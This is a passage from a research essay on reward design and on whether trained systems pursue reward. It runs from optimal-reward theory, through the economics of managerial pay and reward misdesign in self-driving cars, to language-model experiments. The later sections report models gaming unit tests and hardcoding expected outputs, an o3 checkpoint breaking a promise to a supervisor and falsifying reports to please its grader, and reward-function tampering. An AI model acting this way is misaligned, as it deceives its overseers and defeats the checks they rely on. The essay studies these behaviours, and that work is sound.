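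If ε = 1/15 and G = 20, an agent that always tries to move on spends one step in the intermediate state and one at the goal for every 15 steps it waits, so its average reward per step is (−1 + 20)/17 ≈ 1.12. An agent that stays in the intermediate state averages −1, the worst possible result.

Now suppose that the reward function mixes the true reward r of each state with its value V, which includes the rewards that the agent can expect later:

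$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V$$

Marklund and colleagues call β the degree of conflation. Shifting or rescaling the mixed reward does not change which policy is best. If the waiting state has a value of 0, the intermediate state has a value of 16.8, because the goal is one step away. With β = 0.13, the mixed rewards for the three states are 0, 1.31 and 19.9. An agent that stays in the intermediate state collects 1.31 per step, while one that keeps moving averages 1.24. The best policy for the mixed reward is to stay in the intermediate state forever, although 87% of the weight is on the true reward.

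They prove that any degree of conflation has this effect if G is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof in the longer version, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), shows that ε < β/3 and G > 9/β² are sufficient. For β = 0.01, that means a chance of leaving below 1 in 300 and a goal worth more than 90,000.

The theorem assumes an agent that maximises the mixed reward perfectly. The same reward would help a planner that looks only one step ahead and counts the reward of the state it enters. With the true reward, that planner never leaves the waiting state, because the intermediate state has a reward of −1. The mixed reward raises this to 1.31, so the planner moves there and then to the goal, where the mixed reward is 19.9.

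| Agent | Average true reward per step, trained on the true reward | Average true reward per step, trained on the mixed reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looks one step ahead | 0 | 1.12 |
| Maximises the long-run average | 1.12 | −1 |

The reward that compensates for the first agent's shortsightedness misleads the second agent. Dabney and Barto encountered the extreme case, β = 1, when they used optimal values as rewards. Their agent apparently circled among high-value states.

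Marklund and colleagues expect trouble in environments where the agent can't visit the most rewarding states often but can repeatedly visit a state that leads to them and earns much less than average. The two-state example is such an environment, since finishing ends the episode but the agent can enter M repeatedly. The researchers acknowledge that their theorem covers only the three-state example, and that real reward functions are unlikely to fit their definition of conflation exactly.

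Such bonuses can also arise unintentionally. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) give the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A person comparing two short clips in which the robot doesn't reach the treasure will probably prefer the one where it gets closer. The standard way to learn a reward from such choices assumes that people judge only the rewards within each clip, so the learned reward includes a bonus for being close to the treasure.

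Marklund and colleagues prove that this can reach β = 1. If people compare single steps from the same state, judge them by their full future value, and supply unlimited data connecting all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. In their example, with ε = 1/15, the agent then stays in the intermediate state whenever the goal is worth more than about 1.08. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value. Van Roy describes a method that avoids the false assumption by learning reward and value functions together.

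The best evidence outside these small models comes from *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a reward learned from people climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned reward was high as the agent climbed, which fits the explanation that it mixed reward with value, though nobody measured how much it did so.

### When the designer can't write the objective down

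According to the convergence argument, a perfect agent's reward should be the designer's objective itself. This doesn't help a designer who can't state the objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* studies that case and finds that an otherwise harmless error in specifying the objective can become disastrous when the agent is more capable.

In the model, a designer assigns a true reward between −1 and 1 to every possible outcome. The agent receives an approximation of this reward, fixed before it learns about its environment, then learns the environment completely and maximises the approximation. A catastrophe is a true reward below some threshold v, which lies between two benchmarks. The first is the true reward from acting without any information, like a humanoid robot with an untrained network, which falls over and does no great harm. The second is the true reward from competently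 maximising an arbitrary reward, which could mean rearranging the world into something nobody wants. The model is meant for cases where the second benchmark is much lower than the first.

The main theorem gives the minimum information about the true reward that the approximation must contain to keep the expected score at or above v:

$$I \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\left[\,v\log_2\frac{v}{u} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-u}\,\right]$$

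Here u is the average score from maximising the best arbitrary reward, plus half the standard deviation of that score. For each outcome, there is some probability that a fully informed agent would bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the highest of these probabilities. If p is small, any particular good outcome will probably be out of reach, so the approximation has to identify many alternatives.

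Nobody has measured the numbers that determine whether the required information is prohibitive. With v = 0.5 and u = 0.01, the bracket is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the minimum is 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is far less than the text used to train a language model. The paper reaches a much larger figure by supposing that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the approximation would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

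The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing the reward of one outcome doesn't help predict the others. People's preferences are much more regular than that. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share a reward, but still treats the groups as independent. Even then, the bound could stay high if the outcomes in a group tend to be attainable or unattainable together. Both theorems assume that what the agent can bring about is unrelated to what the designer wants.

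A third result concerns limited agents. It gives the agent a baseline way of behaving and penalises it for departing from it:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \lambda \times (\text{expected approximate reward}) \;-\; (\text{distance from the baseline})$$

The number λ sets how hard the agent pursues the approximate reward. If the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in their true results, then some approximation and some positive λ let the agent do better than the best uninformed behaviour, however little information the designer can supply. The paper calls this result Goldilocks' Law. The proof shows that a suitable λ exists but doesn't give a way to find it, and a designer who can't measure the true reward may not notice when λ is too high.

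The paper suggests that designers could also keep updating the reward while the agent acts, a case its theorems don't cover. In the two-state example, the designer would remove the bonus once the planner starts to shuttle.

### Rewards that others can see

Even when the designer knows the objective exactly, a perfect agent can also do better with a reward that differs from it if other people or agents can see the reward and change their behaviour in response.

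Economists studied this in the 1980s to explain why firms might pay managers for sales as well as profit. As *Managerial delegation theory revisited* recounts, Vickers (1985), Fershtman and Judd (1987) and Sklivas (1987) argued that such pay makes a manager more aggressive and forces rivals to produce less.

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and the profit on each unit is 12 minus their total output. Each manager chooses an output, knowing how the other is paid. If firm 1's owner pays its manager an extra b for every unit, the manager of firm 1 maximises

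$$q_1(12 - q_1 - q_2) + b\,q_1,$$

so the best output is q₁ = (12 + b − q₂)/2. If both managers maximise profit, each produces 4 units, the profit per unit is 4, and each firm earns 16. If firm 1 adds a bonus of 3, its manager produces 6 units and the other manager responds by producing 3. The profit per unit falls to 3, but firm 1 earns 18. (The bonus affects only what the manager tries to maximise, so these profits don't deduct it. The owner could lower the manager's fixed salary to compensate.)

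| Managers' pay | Output of firm 1 | Output of firm 2 | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profit only, in both firms | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Firm 1 adds 3 per unit, and firm 2 knows | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Firm 1 adds 3 per unit in secret | 5.5 | 4 | 13.75 | 10 |
| Each firm adds the best bonus given the other's | 4.8 | 4.8 | 11.52 | 11.52 |

The managers know the market and choose perfectly, so the bonus isn't making up for any limits in their abilities. Firm 1 gains because its rival cuts output from 4 to 3, and the rival does so only because it knows about the bonus. A manager paid for profit alone couldn't get the same result by promising to produce 6 units. If the rival believed the promise and produced 3, the manager would make more profit by producing 4.5, so the rival has no reason to believe it.

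The convergence argument doesn't cover this case because it treats the environment as fixed. In Sorg's equation, the reward changes only the agent's behaviour. Here it also changes the rival's, so the best possible score against a rival who produces 4 units is no longer an upper limit.

In the last row, both owners use the method. Each owner's best bonus is then 2.4, and both firms earn less than if neither owner had offered a bonus. But neither owner can do better by being the only one to drop it.

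The direction of the distortion depends on the kind of competition. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) found that when firms compete on quantity, owners pay managers more for an extra sale than the profit it brings. When firms sell different products and compete on price, owners pay less than that profit. A manager who is less eager to sell keeps the price high, which encourages the rival to do the same. The paper also found that, under quantity competition, pay tracks profit more closely if owners are uncertain about costs when they write the contracts, and less closely if the firms' costs are correlated.

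Hiding the reward from the rival removes the advantage. In the third row of the table, the rival expects a manager who maximises profit and produces 4 units, so the secret bonus only makes firm 1 produce too much. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, found a similar contrast when preferences evolve by natural selection. Selection can sustain behaviour that wouldn't be an equilibrium among players who cared only about fitness if players can see each other's preferences, but stable behaviour has to be such an equilibrium if preferences are hidden.

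That result assumes that players meet at random. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, kept preferences hidden but let players meet others of their own type more often than chance would predict, as relatives do. Selection then favours a preference that gives some weight, κ, to what would happen if the other player acted in the same way:

$$(1-\kappa)\times(\text{own payoff}) \;+\; \kappa\times(\text{own payoff if both acted this way})$$

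The stable κ equals the degree to which players tend to meet others of their own type, so it is zero when they meet at random. In the two-firm example, players with this preference would each produce 12/(3 + κ) units. Each produces 4 and earns 16 when κ = 0, but produces 3 and earns 18 when κ = 1, which is the most that two equal firms can earn. Players do not see each other's preferences here, but a player's type still predicts how its opponents will behave, so the reward is again linked to the score by more than the agent's own actions.

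## What a written reward function says about its author's goals

In the example of the two firms, the rival reads the manager's contract to predict what the manager will do. If the rival took the contract as a statement of what the owner wants, it would conclude that the owner values sales for their own sake, when the owner only wants profit. Any reward function can mislead a reader in this way. A literal reading treats the rewards as what their author wants, while an instrumental reading assumes the author chose them for their effect on a particular agent, so they may reveal little about the goal.

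### Rewards written by trial and error

In their standard reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) notes that they break this rule themselves by giving one of their agents a bonus for actions it hasn't tried recently. Practitioners routinely break it too. Of 24 experts surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error, changing the reward until the trained agent behaved well. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 10 of 11 people who tuned rewards for a simulated lunar lander chose ones that gave frequent feedback over ones that mainly rewarded the outcome.

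Trial and error is an informal search for the optimal reward, so its result should depend on the agent. Booth and colleagues measured this dependence in a version of the Hungry-Thirsty world with 200-step episodes, where the objective is the number of steps without hunger. They ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well Q-learners did with them, then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Each score averaged only ten runs, and noise lowers such correlations, but the largest differences persisted in 1,000 further runs.

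They also trained four algorithms on 107 rewards that people had written. Under one reward, agents trained with DDQN (a neural-network version of Q-learning) averaged 232,055 steps without hunger out of a million, while agents trained with A2C (a policy gradient method) averaged 107 steps. That was an extreme case picked from many, and in 30 new runs the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. For A2C and PPO, the best of the 107 rewards was the objective itself.

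The 107 rewards came from a study of 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, over half of them doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Every available algorithm could learn from the plain objective, yet 97% of participants added other rewards.

Booth and colleagues retrained standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C on every reward that each of 22 participants had tried. Fifteen of the 22 (68%) had rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of these algorithms. One participant had given up a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN for one that scored 1,031. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting to the participant's own algorithm or settings. But the test didn't include the algorithm and settings each participant had used, so it can't rule out that some of the 15 simply chose badly.

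When food and water were in opposite corners, 53% of the final rewards were wrong even for an agent that maximised them perfectly. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy for this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. Most participants (83%) had rated how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. So a reward that differs from its author's goal may help the agent, but it may also be a mistake.

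### Cars that prefer to crash

In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) examined the rewards in 19 papers on automated driving. They judged that 13 included hints about how to drive, such as a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. For nine of the reward functions, they could compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked, and seven of the nine gave the crash a higher total reward.

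Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* sets out one of the other two reward functions in full. That function gives 1 for getting through an intersection and −10 for a collision. If we ignore a small penalty for time, ten successful crossings cancel out one crash, so driving scores higher than staying parked if the agent crashes less than once in 11 attempts. Even the most cautious of the nine reward functions favours driving over staying parked when the agent crashes at 2,000 times the estimated rate for drunk American 16- and 17-year-olds.

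These researchers probably kept the crash penalty low because a car that drives badly and loses a lot for each crash will learn not to move, rather than because they wanted cars to crash. Knox and colleagues accept that a large penalty can have this effect, but propose setting the true penalty separately and raising the agent's penalty towards it as its driving improves. Of the papers they examined closely, eight used rewards as hints to guide learning, and none of the eight said which rewards were hints and which expressed the goal, so readers have to guess.

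### Can people read a reward?

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) compared rewards with goals, meaning lists of facts that should be true at the end of a task. Fifteen people without AI expertise watched videos of three simple tasks, such as a robot moving a suitcase, and tried to specify the behaviour in both ways. They got 47% of the rewards right but only 18% of the goals. The usual mistake with goals was to include a fact that was no longer true at the end, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot had put it down. In a follow-up with five people, the videos showed when facts stopped being true, and the figures rose to 67% for rewards and 73% for goals.

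Another 15 people saw a correct goal or reward and chose which of three videos matched it. They were right 93% of the time with goals and 91% with rewards. Even so, most participants preferred goals, and writing a reward took them nearly twice as long.

These results look much better than the experts' results in the Hungry-Thirsty world, but the tasks were more forgiving because nothing happened by chance and the agents couldn't get stuck in loops. Points for holding the suitcase did no harm if the best behaviour still matched the video, and most of the correct rewards contained more entries than they needed. The study shows that people can predict what a capable agent will do with a simple reward, but not that they can tell which entries the reward's author cares about.

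### The reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose a way to infer the author's goal. They treat the written reward as evidence about the true objective, to be read in light of the environment the designer had in mind. The inference has four steps:

1. Describe each route ξ by its features φ(ξ), such as how many squares of grass, dirt and lava it crosses. The true objective is a set of weights w\* on these features, and the written reward is another set, w̃.
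2. Predict which routes the agent would take in the training environment M̃ if it were given w̃.
3. Assume that the designer was more likely to write w̃ if those routes score well on the true objective:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \;\big|\; \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\,\big]\Big)$$

4. Use Bayes' rule to turn this into a probability for each possible w\*, given the reward that the designer wrote.

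Here π is the designer's model of how the agent behaves, and β measures how well the designer chooses rewards. If β were 0, the written reward would provide no evidence of the designer's goals.

Suppose a robot can reach its target by a shortcut over grass or a detour on dirt, and the designer writes a reward that makes it take the detour. The only alternative reward leads to the shortcut, and β = 1. If the designer dislikes grass and values the detour 2 points more than the shortcut, the probability of writing the detour reward is 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. If the designer values the shortcut 2 points more, the probability is 0.12. A designer who dislikes both grass and lava would also write the detour reward with probability 0.88, because the training map has no lava. If these three objectives were equally likely beforehand, their probabilities are now 47%, 6% and 47%, in that order.

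The written reward gives lava a weight of zero, but the robot has learned nothing about whether the designer minds lava. It therefore plans cautiously, scoring each square by the plausible objective that rates it lowest.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on grid maps where lava covered none of the training squares and 5% of the test squares. Robots that took the reward literally often drove into the lava, while robots that made the inference mostly avoided it. The inference also helped when two sensors whose readings had always matched in training gave different readings for lava, one indicating grass and the other the target. It still helped when the robot had no lava feature, only 50 raw measurements per square. The task was much harder for every method when the designer's reward relied on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

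The cautious robot would also avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) reduces the uncertainty about the designer's goals by proposing further environments for the designer to consider. In simulations, this method did better than using the written reward literally.

The lava experiments don't test the assumption about designers, because no people wrote rewards in them. The Hungry-Thirsty study partly supports it, since 83% of the experts' rewards were right for the easiest layouts but only 47% for the hardest. But the formula treats mistakes as random, and many of the experts made the same mistake of forgetting that rewards accumulate.

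### Reading a reward written for a limited agent

The formula also requires a model of the agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer expects nearly optimal behaviour. This assumption leads to the wrong conclusion if the designer chose the reward to compensate for the agent's limits.

In the two-state example, suppose the designer could give the agent either the plain objective or the reward with a bonus of 2 for entering M, and chose the bonus. A reader thinks it equally likely beforehand that the designer cares only about the original objective or also values each visit to M at 2 points. With β = 1, the formula gives:

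| What the reader assumes about the agent | Probability of choosing the bonus, original objective | Probability of choosing the bonus, visits to M also valued | Reader's conclusion: designer values visits to M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It looks one step ahead | 0.82 | 0.97 | 54% |
| It plans to the end of the episode | 0.02 | 0.98 | 98% |

With the bonus, an agent that plans to the end repeatedly enters and leaves M and scores −2.0 on the original objective, so a designer who cared only about that objective would rarely choose the bonus for such an agent. A reader who wrongly assumes that the agent plans to the end is almost certain that the designer values M for its own sake. A reader who knows that the agent looks only one step ahead reasonably remains undecided, because the bonus would help that agent under either objective.

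The formula allows for a limited agent, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest trying models that plan approximately. But the reader would need to know the agent in detail, since even a different discount factor can change how the rewards rank. The reader would also need to know which rewards the designer considered. The full formula compares the written reward with every possible alternative, but the experts in the Hungry-Thirsty study tried only about four each.

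An agent that infers its designer's objective from its own reward function can end up serving that objective worse. Suppose the shortsighted planner works out that the designer doesn't value M, so it drops the bonus. It then goes back to taking the immediate reward and scores 0.5 instead of 2.0. An agent that understands why it was given a bonus may still need the bonus to act well. It would do better to keep learning from its reward and use the inferred objective to check the behavior that reward produces.

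### Whose goal, and which job

Formal work on what rewards can express distinguishes the designer from the agent. In one thought experiment, a designer, Alice, wants a learning agent, Bob, to do something. The thought experiment separates the question of what task Alice has in mind from the question of how she can use rewards to get Bob to pursue it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* draws a related distinction between subjective and objective goals. With *subjective goals*, the preferences are the agent's, and the agent can compute the reward from its own observations. With *objective goals*, the preferences are the designer's, and the designer sends the agent a signal based on what the designer observes.

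In both cases, the reward has to rank behaviour as the preferences do, so a reader could take it literally. The optimal reward problem has no such requirement. To interpret the reward, even a reader who knows that the goal is the designer's must therefore also know whether the designer meant the reward to express that goal or to help the agent reach it.

### Writing the objective down separately

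The literal reading is simple and lets people audit a reward without knowing anything about the learner. Knox and colleagues needed only arithmetic to find that seven reward functions ranked crashing above staying parked. A reward that states the goal is also safer to give to a new agent, which may learn slowly from it but won't pursue a bonus designed for an earlier agent. It also allows fair comparisons between algorithms, whereas a reward tuned to one algorithm will favour it.

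Treating a written reward as a tool for producing good behavior, rather than as a statement of the designer's goals, fits what designers do. Allowing rewards that differ from the designer's objective also gives limited agents better results. But it makes it harder for an auditor to tell whether a reward is wrong. A large penalty for eating fish might be a sign error, or it might be a sensible way to help an agent that runs for only 20,000 steps.

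Designers can avoid this choice by writing two functions, an objective and an agent reward, as Sorg proposed and Booth and colleagues also recommend. Anyone can then read the objective literally, and the designer can tune the agent reward by trial and error. Knox suggests plotting the total of each during training. If the agent's reward keeps rising while the objective falls, the agent is exploiting the hints in its reward.

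Knox would also use separate discount factors for training the agent and for judging its performance. With ten steps per second and γ = 0.99, a reward 23 seconds away keeps only a tenth of its value. Discounting this steeply may help a driving agent learn, but few passengers would want to judge a trip that way.

This remedy depends on the separate objective being right. One way to check the objective is to compare it with people's judgements. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) does this with a coefficient that measures how well a reward's ranking of behaviours matches an expert's.

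*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found that the check is needed. It tested systems in which language models write the rewards, and scored the trained agents with separate rewards supplied with each environment. On walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, nine of 67 trained agents earned more than 75% of the available score, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Robots scripted to hop backwards or rock in place scored about as well. In a care task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

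Only two people, both researchers on the study, rated the agents, so the study is small. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 on whether an agent had completed its task, but only 0.54 on whether it had done so in the way they expected. Even two people who know the task well may disagree too much about how an agent should do it to write that part of the objective down.

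## What reward does to the model that is trained on it

Knowing exactly what a reward's designer wanted is not enough to determine what the trained system will pursue. This is easy to find out for a planner, because it uses its reward function to score possible actions before every move and takes the highest-scoring one. A language model trained by a policy gradient method does not use the reward function when it answers. Training uses the reward to adjust the network's weights, and the developer can then delete the reward function without changing the model's answers.

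In the two-state example with a bonus of 2 for entering M, a planner of depth 3 moves back and forth, collecting 8.0 in rewards while the designer gets −2.0. Suppose a policy gradient method trains a network on the same reward, and the network has finished every time it reached M. It earns 4.0 per episode, and the designer gets 2.0. The network isn't maximising its reward, because going back would earn more. But it has never taken that action, so the extra reward has never strengthened it.

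### Reward as reinforcement

The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner made a general version of this argument in 2022, saying that reward makes the computations that led to it more likely to recur in similar situations. He imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the robot's network is probably processing the rubbish and the bin, so the reward strengthens those computations.

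The robot may later learn that the button changes its network. It could then press the button itself, but training has not strengthened any tendency to do so. Pressing it would also make the robot care more about buttons and less about rubbish, which a robot that cares about rubbish has reason to avoid.

Turner concluded that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning won't come to value the reward signal above everything else, and that a reward determines what gets reinforced rather than measuring how good an outcome is. He considered reward shaping the most prominent counterexample to the idea that rewards express final preferences. Like Sorg, he treats reward as a tool to be chosen for its effects, but Sorg judges those effects by the designer's score, while Turner is concerned with what the network has learned to compute.

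Some theorems guarantee that an algorithm will find the best policy for its reward, which seems to contradict Turner. He replies that their conditions don't hold in the real world. If a drug on the other side of the world would produce an enormous reward, an algorithm that met those conditions would eventually send the agent there to take it. But an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

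His argument focused on policy gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. He made an exception for AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward by definition, and suspected that the key factor is how much of an agent's computation is search when it acts. The planners in the optimal reward experiments use almost all their computation for search, so results about them may not apply to trained networks.

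### Selecting for reward

One reply is that developers select for high reward, whatever happens inside the network, so they should get a system that seeks reward. Turner accepts that they select for high reward, but points out that they also select for everything that reliably accompanies it. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training equally favours seeking reward, the goal and red objects. He adds that evolution selected for fitness without producing animals that aim to maximise it.

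The comparison with evolution may not fit a capable language model. In Samuelson and Swinkels's account, organisms benefit from desiring things other than fitness because they misjudge how their actions affect it. An organism that judged correctly would do best to care only about fitness. A language model that can accurately predict what its grader will reward is closer to that organism than most animals are.

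Other researchers describe training as selection among the computations inside a network. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes a version called the behavioral selection model. A *cognitive pattern* is a computation that influences the AI's actions, and its influence is how much the actions depend on it. Selection increases or decreases each pattern's influence. On this view, reasoning about reward is one pattern among many, and whether it dominates depends on the training.

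### What Turner kept and what he withdrew

Language models later turned out to cheat on tasks fairly often, and people asked Turner whether this proved him wrong. He answered that "reward hacking" refers to two things. In *specification gaming*, a model finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, such as writing the expected test results into its code. In *reward optimisation*, it pursues reward for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function to always return the largest possible number. He says nearly all observed cases are specification gaming, whereas his 2022 argument was about reward optimisation.

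Turner therefore keeps his claims that reward is not by definition a trained system's goal, that realistic reward functions don't represent goals, and that trained systems won't primarily pursue the reward signal. To support the last claim, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude gradually towards changing its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But as Turner acknowledges, a model could choose every action to get reward without tampering with the reward function. Its written reasoning wouldn't establish whether it was doing this, because "to get higher reward" may just be a loose way of saying "to do well".

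Turner withdrew his 2022 argument that an agent has no concept of reward early in training, so reward can't strengthen thoughts about reward until other goals are in place. That may be true of a robot that starts with a random network, but a language model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did, partly for this reason and partly because models may have learned the stereotype that clever AIs chase reward.

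He still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously, and has published criteria for proving him wrong. When a system faces a clear choice between getting a higher reward signal and completing the task, it would have to choose the signal more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the signal. The behaviour must come from ordinary reinforcement learning, not from instructions or demonstrations. A stricter version also requires evidence that the system isn't just imitating what it has read about misbehaving AIs.

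### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

A model that does what its grader rewards and one that does what its developers intend will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Their test has four steps:

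1. Choose two ways of writing code that are equally good, such as building a list with a loop or with a one-line "comprehension".
2. Generate about 4,600 documents, including news articles and internal memos, that describe the grader as preferring comprehensions, and another 4,600 that describe users as preferring loops.
3. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
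4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

The documents describe only what the grader and users prefer, never how an AI responded, so the model can't simply imitate the behaviour in them. The *grader gap* is

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where R is how often the model's code has feature f. In the first term, the model has learned that the grader G prefers f and the other party D prefers the alternative. In the second, it has learned the reverse. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. When averaging over several features, Højmark and colleagues compare log-odds instead, because a rate that is already near 0% or 100% can't move much further.

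The second party is needed because, in early trials where the documents described only one party's preference, models inferred that others would share it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership started using comprehensions after reading that EU law required them, because it inferred that the leadership would want to comply.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They think this version had not learned its role well enough, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader. Still, a small grader gap is weak evidence by itself.

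### What changed during training

They then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a single training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation, though the increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. Preferences among the other three changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents described.

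In another experiment, the model had to choose between honesty and finishing the task. It needed a restricted editing tool to complete some code, but could get permission to use the tool only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that demands honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
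| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned from any of these documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task had little effect, while learning that it rewarded honesty had a large one. In a second test, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports, the difference was also small early in training and large later.

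Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on code with a reward for passing unit tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap for comprehensions rose with this training from 33 points to 86 in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, and comprehensions have nothing to do with it, so the training seems to have taught the models something broader than editing tests.

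The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run, mostly on short coding tasks. Training a model on thousands of documents may also change more than the belief they target. Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations for the increase, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, and found that none accounted for it.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs strongly enough. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret, because their method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably.

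### What this means for Turner's claims

The o3 results don't meet Turner's criteria. When the model breaks its promise, it both finishes the task and gets the reward, so it never has to choose between them. The experiment didn't test whether the model would try to alter the reward signal. It also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval for another purpose, such as avoiding modification.

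One transcript comes closer. A user asked for an odd number, but the prompt also contained data describing a grader that rewarded even ones. The late checkpoint answered with an even number. However, the researchers picked this example by hand.

The results support Turner's claim that reward isn't by definition a trained system's goal, because reward-seeking varied so much between checkpoints and models. But they count against a more reassuring reading of his argument, in which a trained model follows habits that reward has strengthened and doesn't consider graders. The late checkpoint's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded, which is a problem for its developers even if the model would never tamper with its reward function.

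Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to exploit for reward. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

### Why a trait spreads

Reward-seeking may be one of many traits that training makes more common without anyone intending it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how the average value of a trait changes between generations. Here the population consists of a model's possible answers. Each answer has a trait score s, and ω is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average trait level T then changes by

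$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s].$$

The first term is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to become more likely. The second term accounts for changes in an answer's own trait score and is zero for any trait that can be judged from the text alone.

Suppose a model follows the user's suggestion in half of its answers, and half of its answers are correct:

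| Type of answer | Probability before | ω | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, follows the suggestion | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| Correct, ignores the suggestion | 0.20 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Wrong, follows the suggestion | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Wrong, ignores the suggestion | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.24 |

The reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, but the model now follows the suggestion 52% of the time because following it was more common among correct answers. The increase of 0.02 equals the covariance. This covariance determines whether a trait becomes more or less common as the probabilities change, and reward variance affects how quickly they change.

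Soubki and colleagues tested a similar case with a small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on correctness. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test.

The Price equation closely matched the measured changes, which shows that a sample of answers is enough to estimate the change. The match isn't evidence for the equation itself, which is true by algebra. Calculating ω also requires the model from after the update, so the equation can account for a change but not predict it. Following suggestions contributed to success in this experiment, because with four options, copying a suggestion that is right half the time earns twice as much reward on average as guessing.

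In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Van der Weij and colleagues try to measure what drives such changes. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

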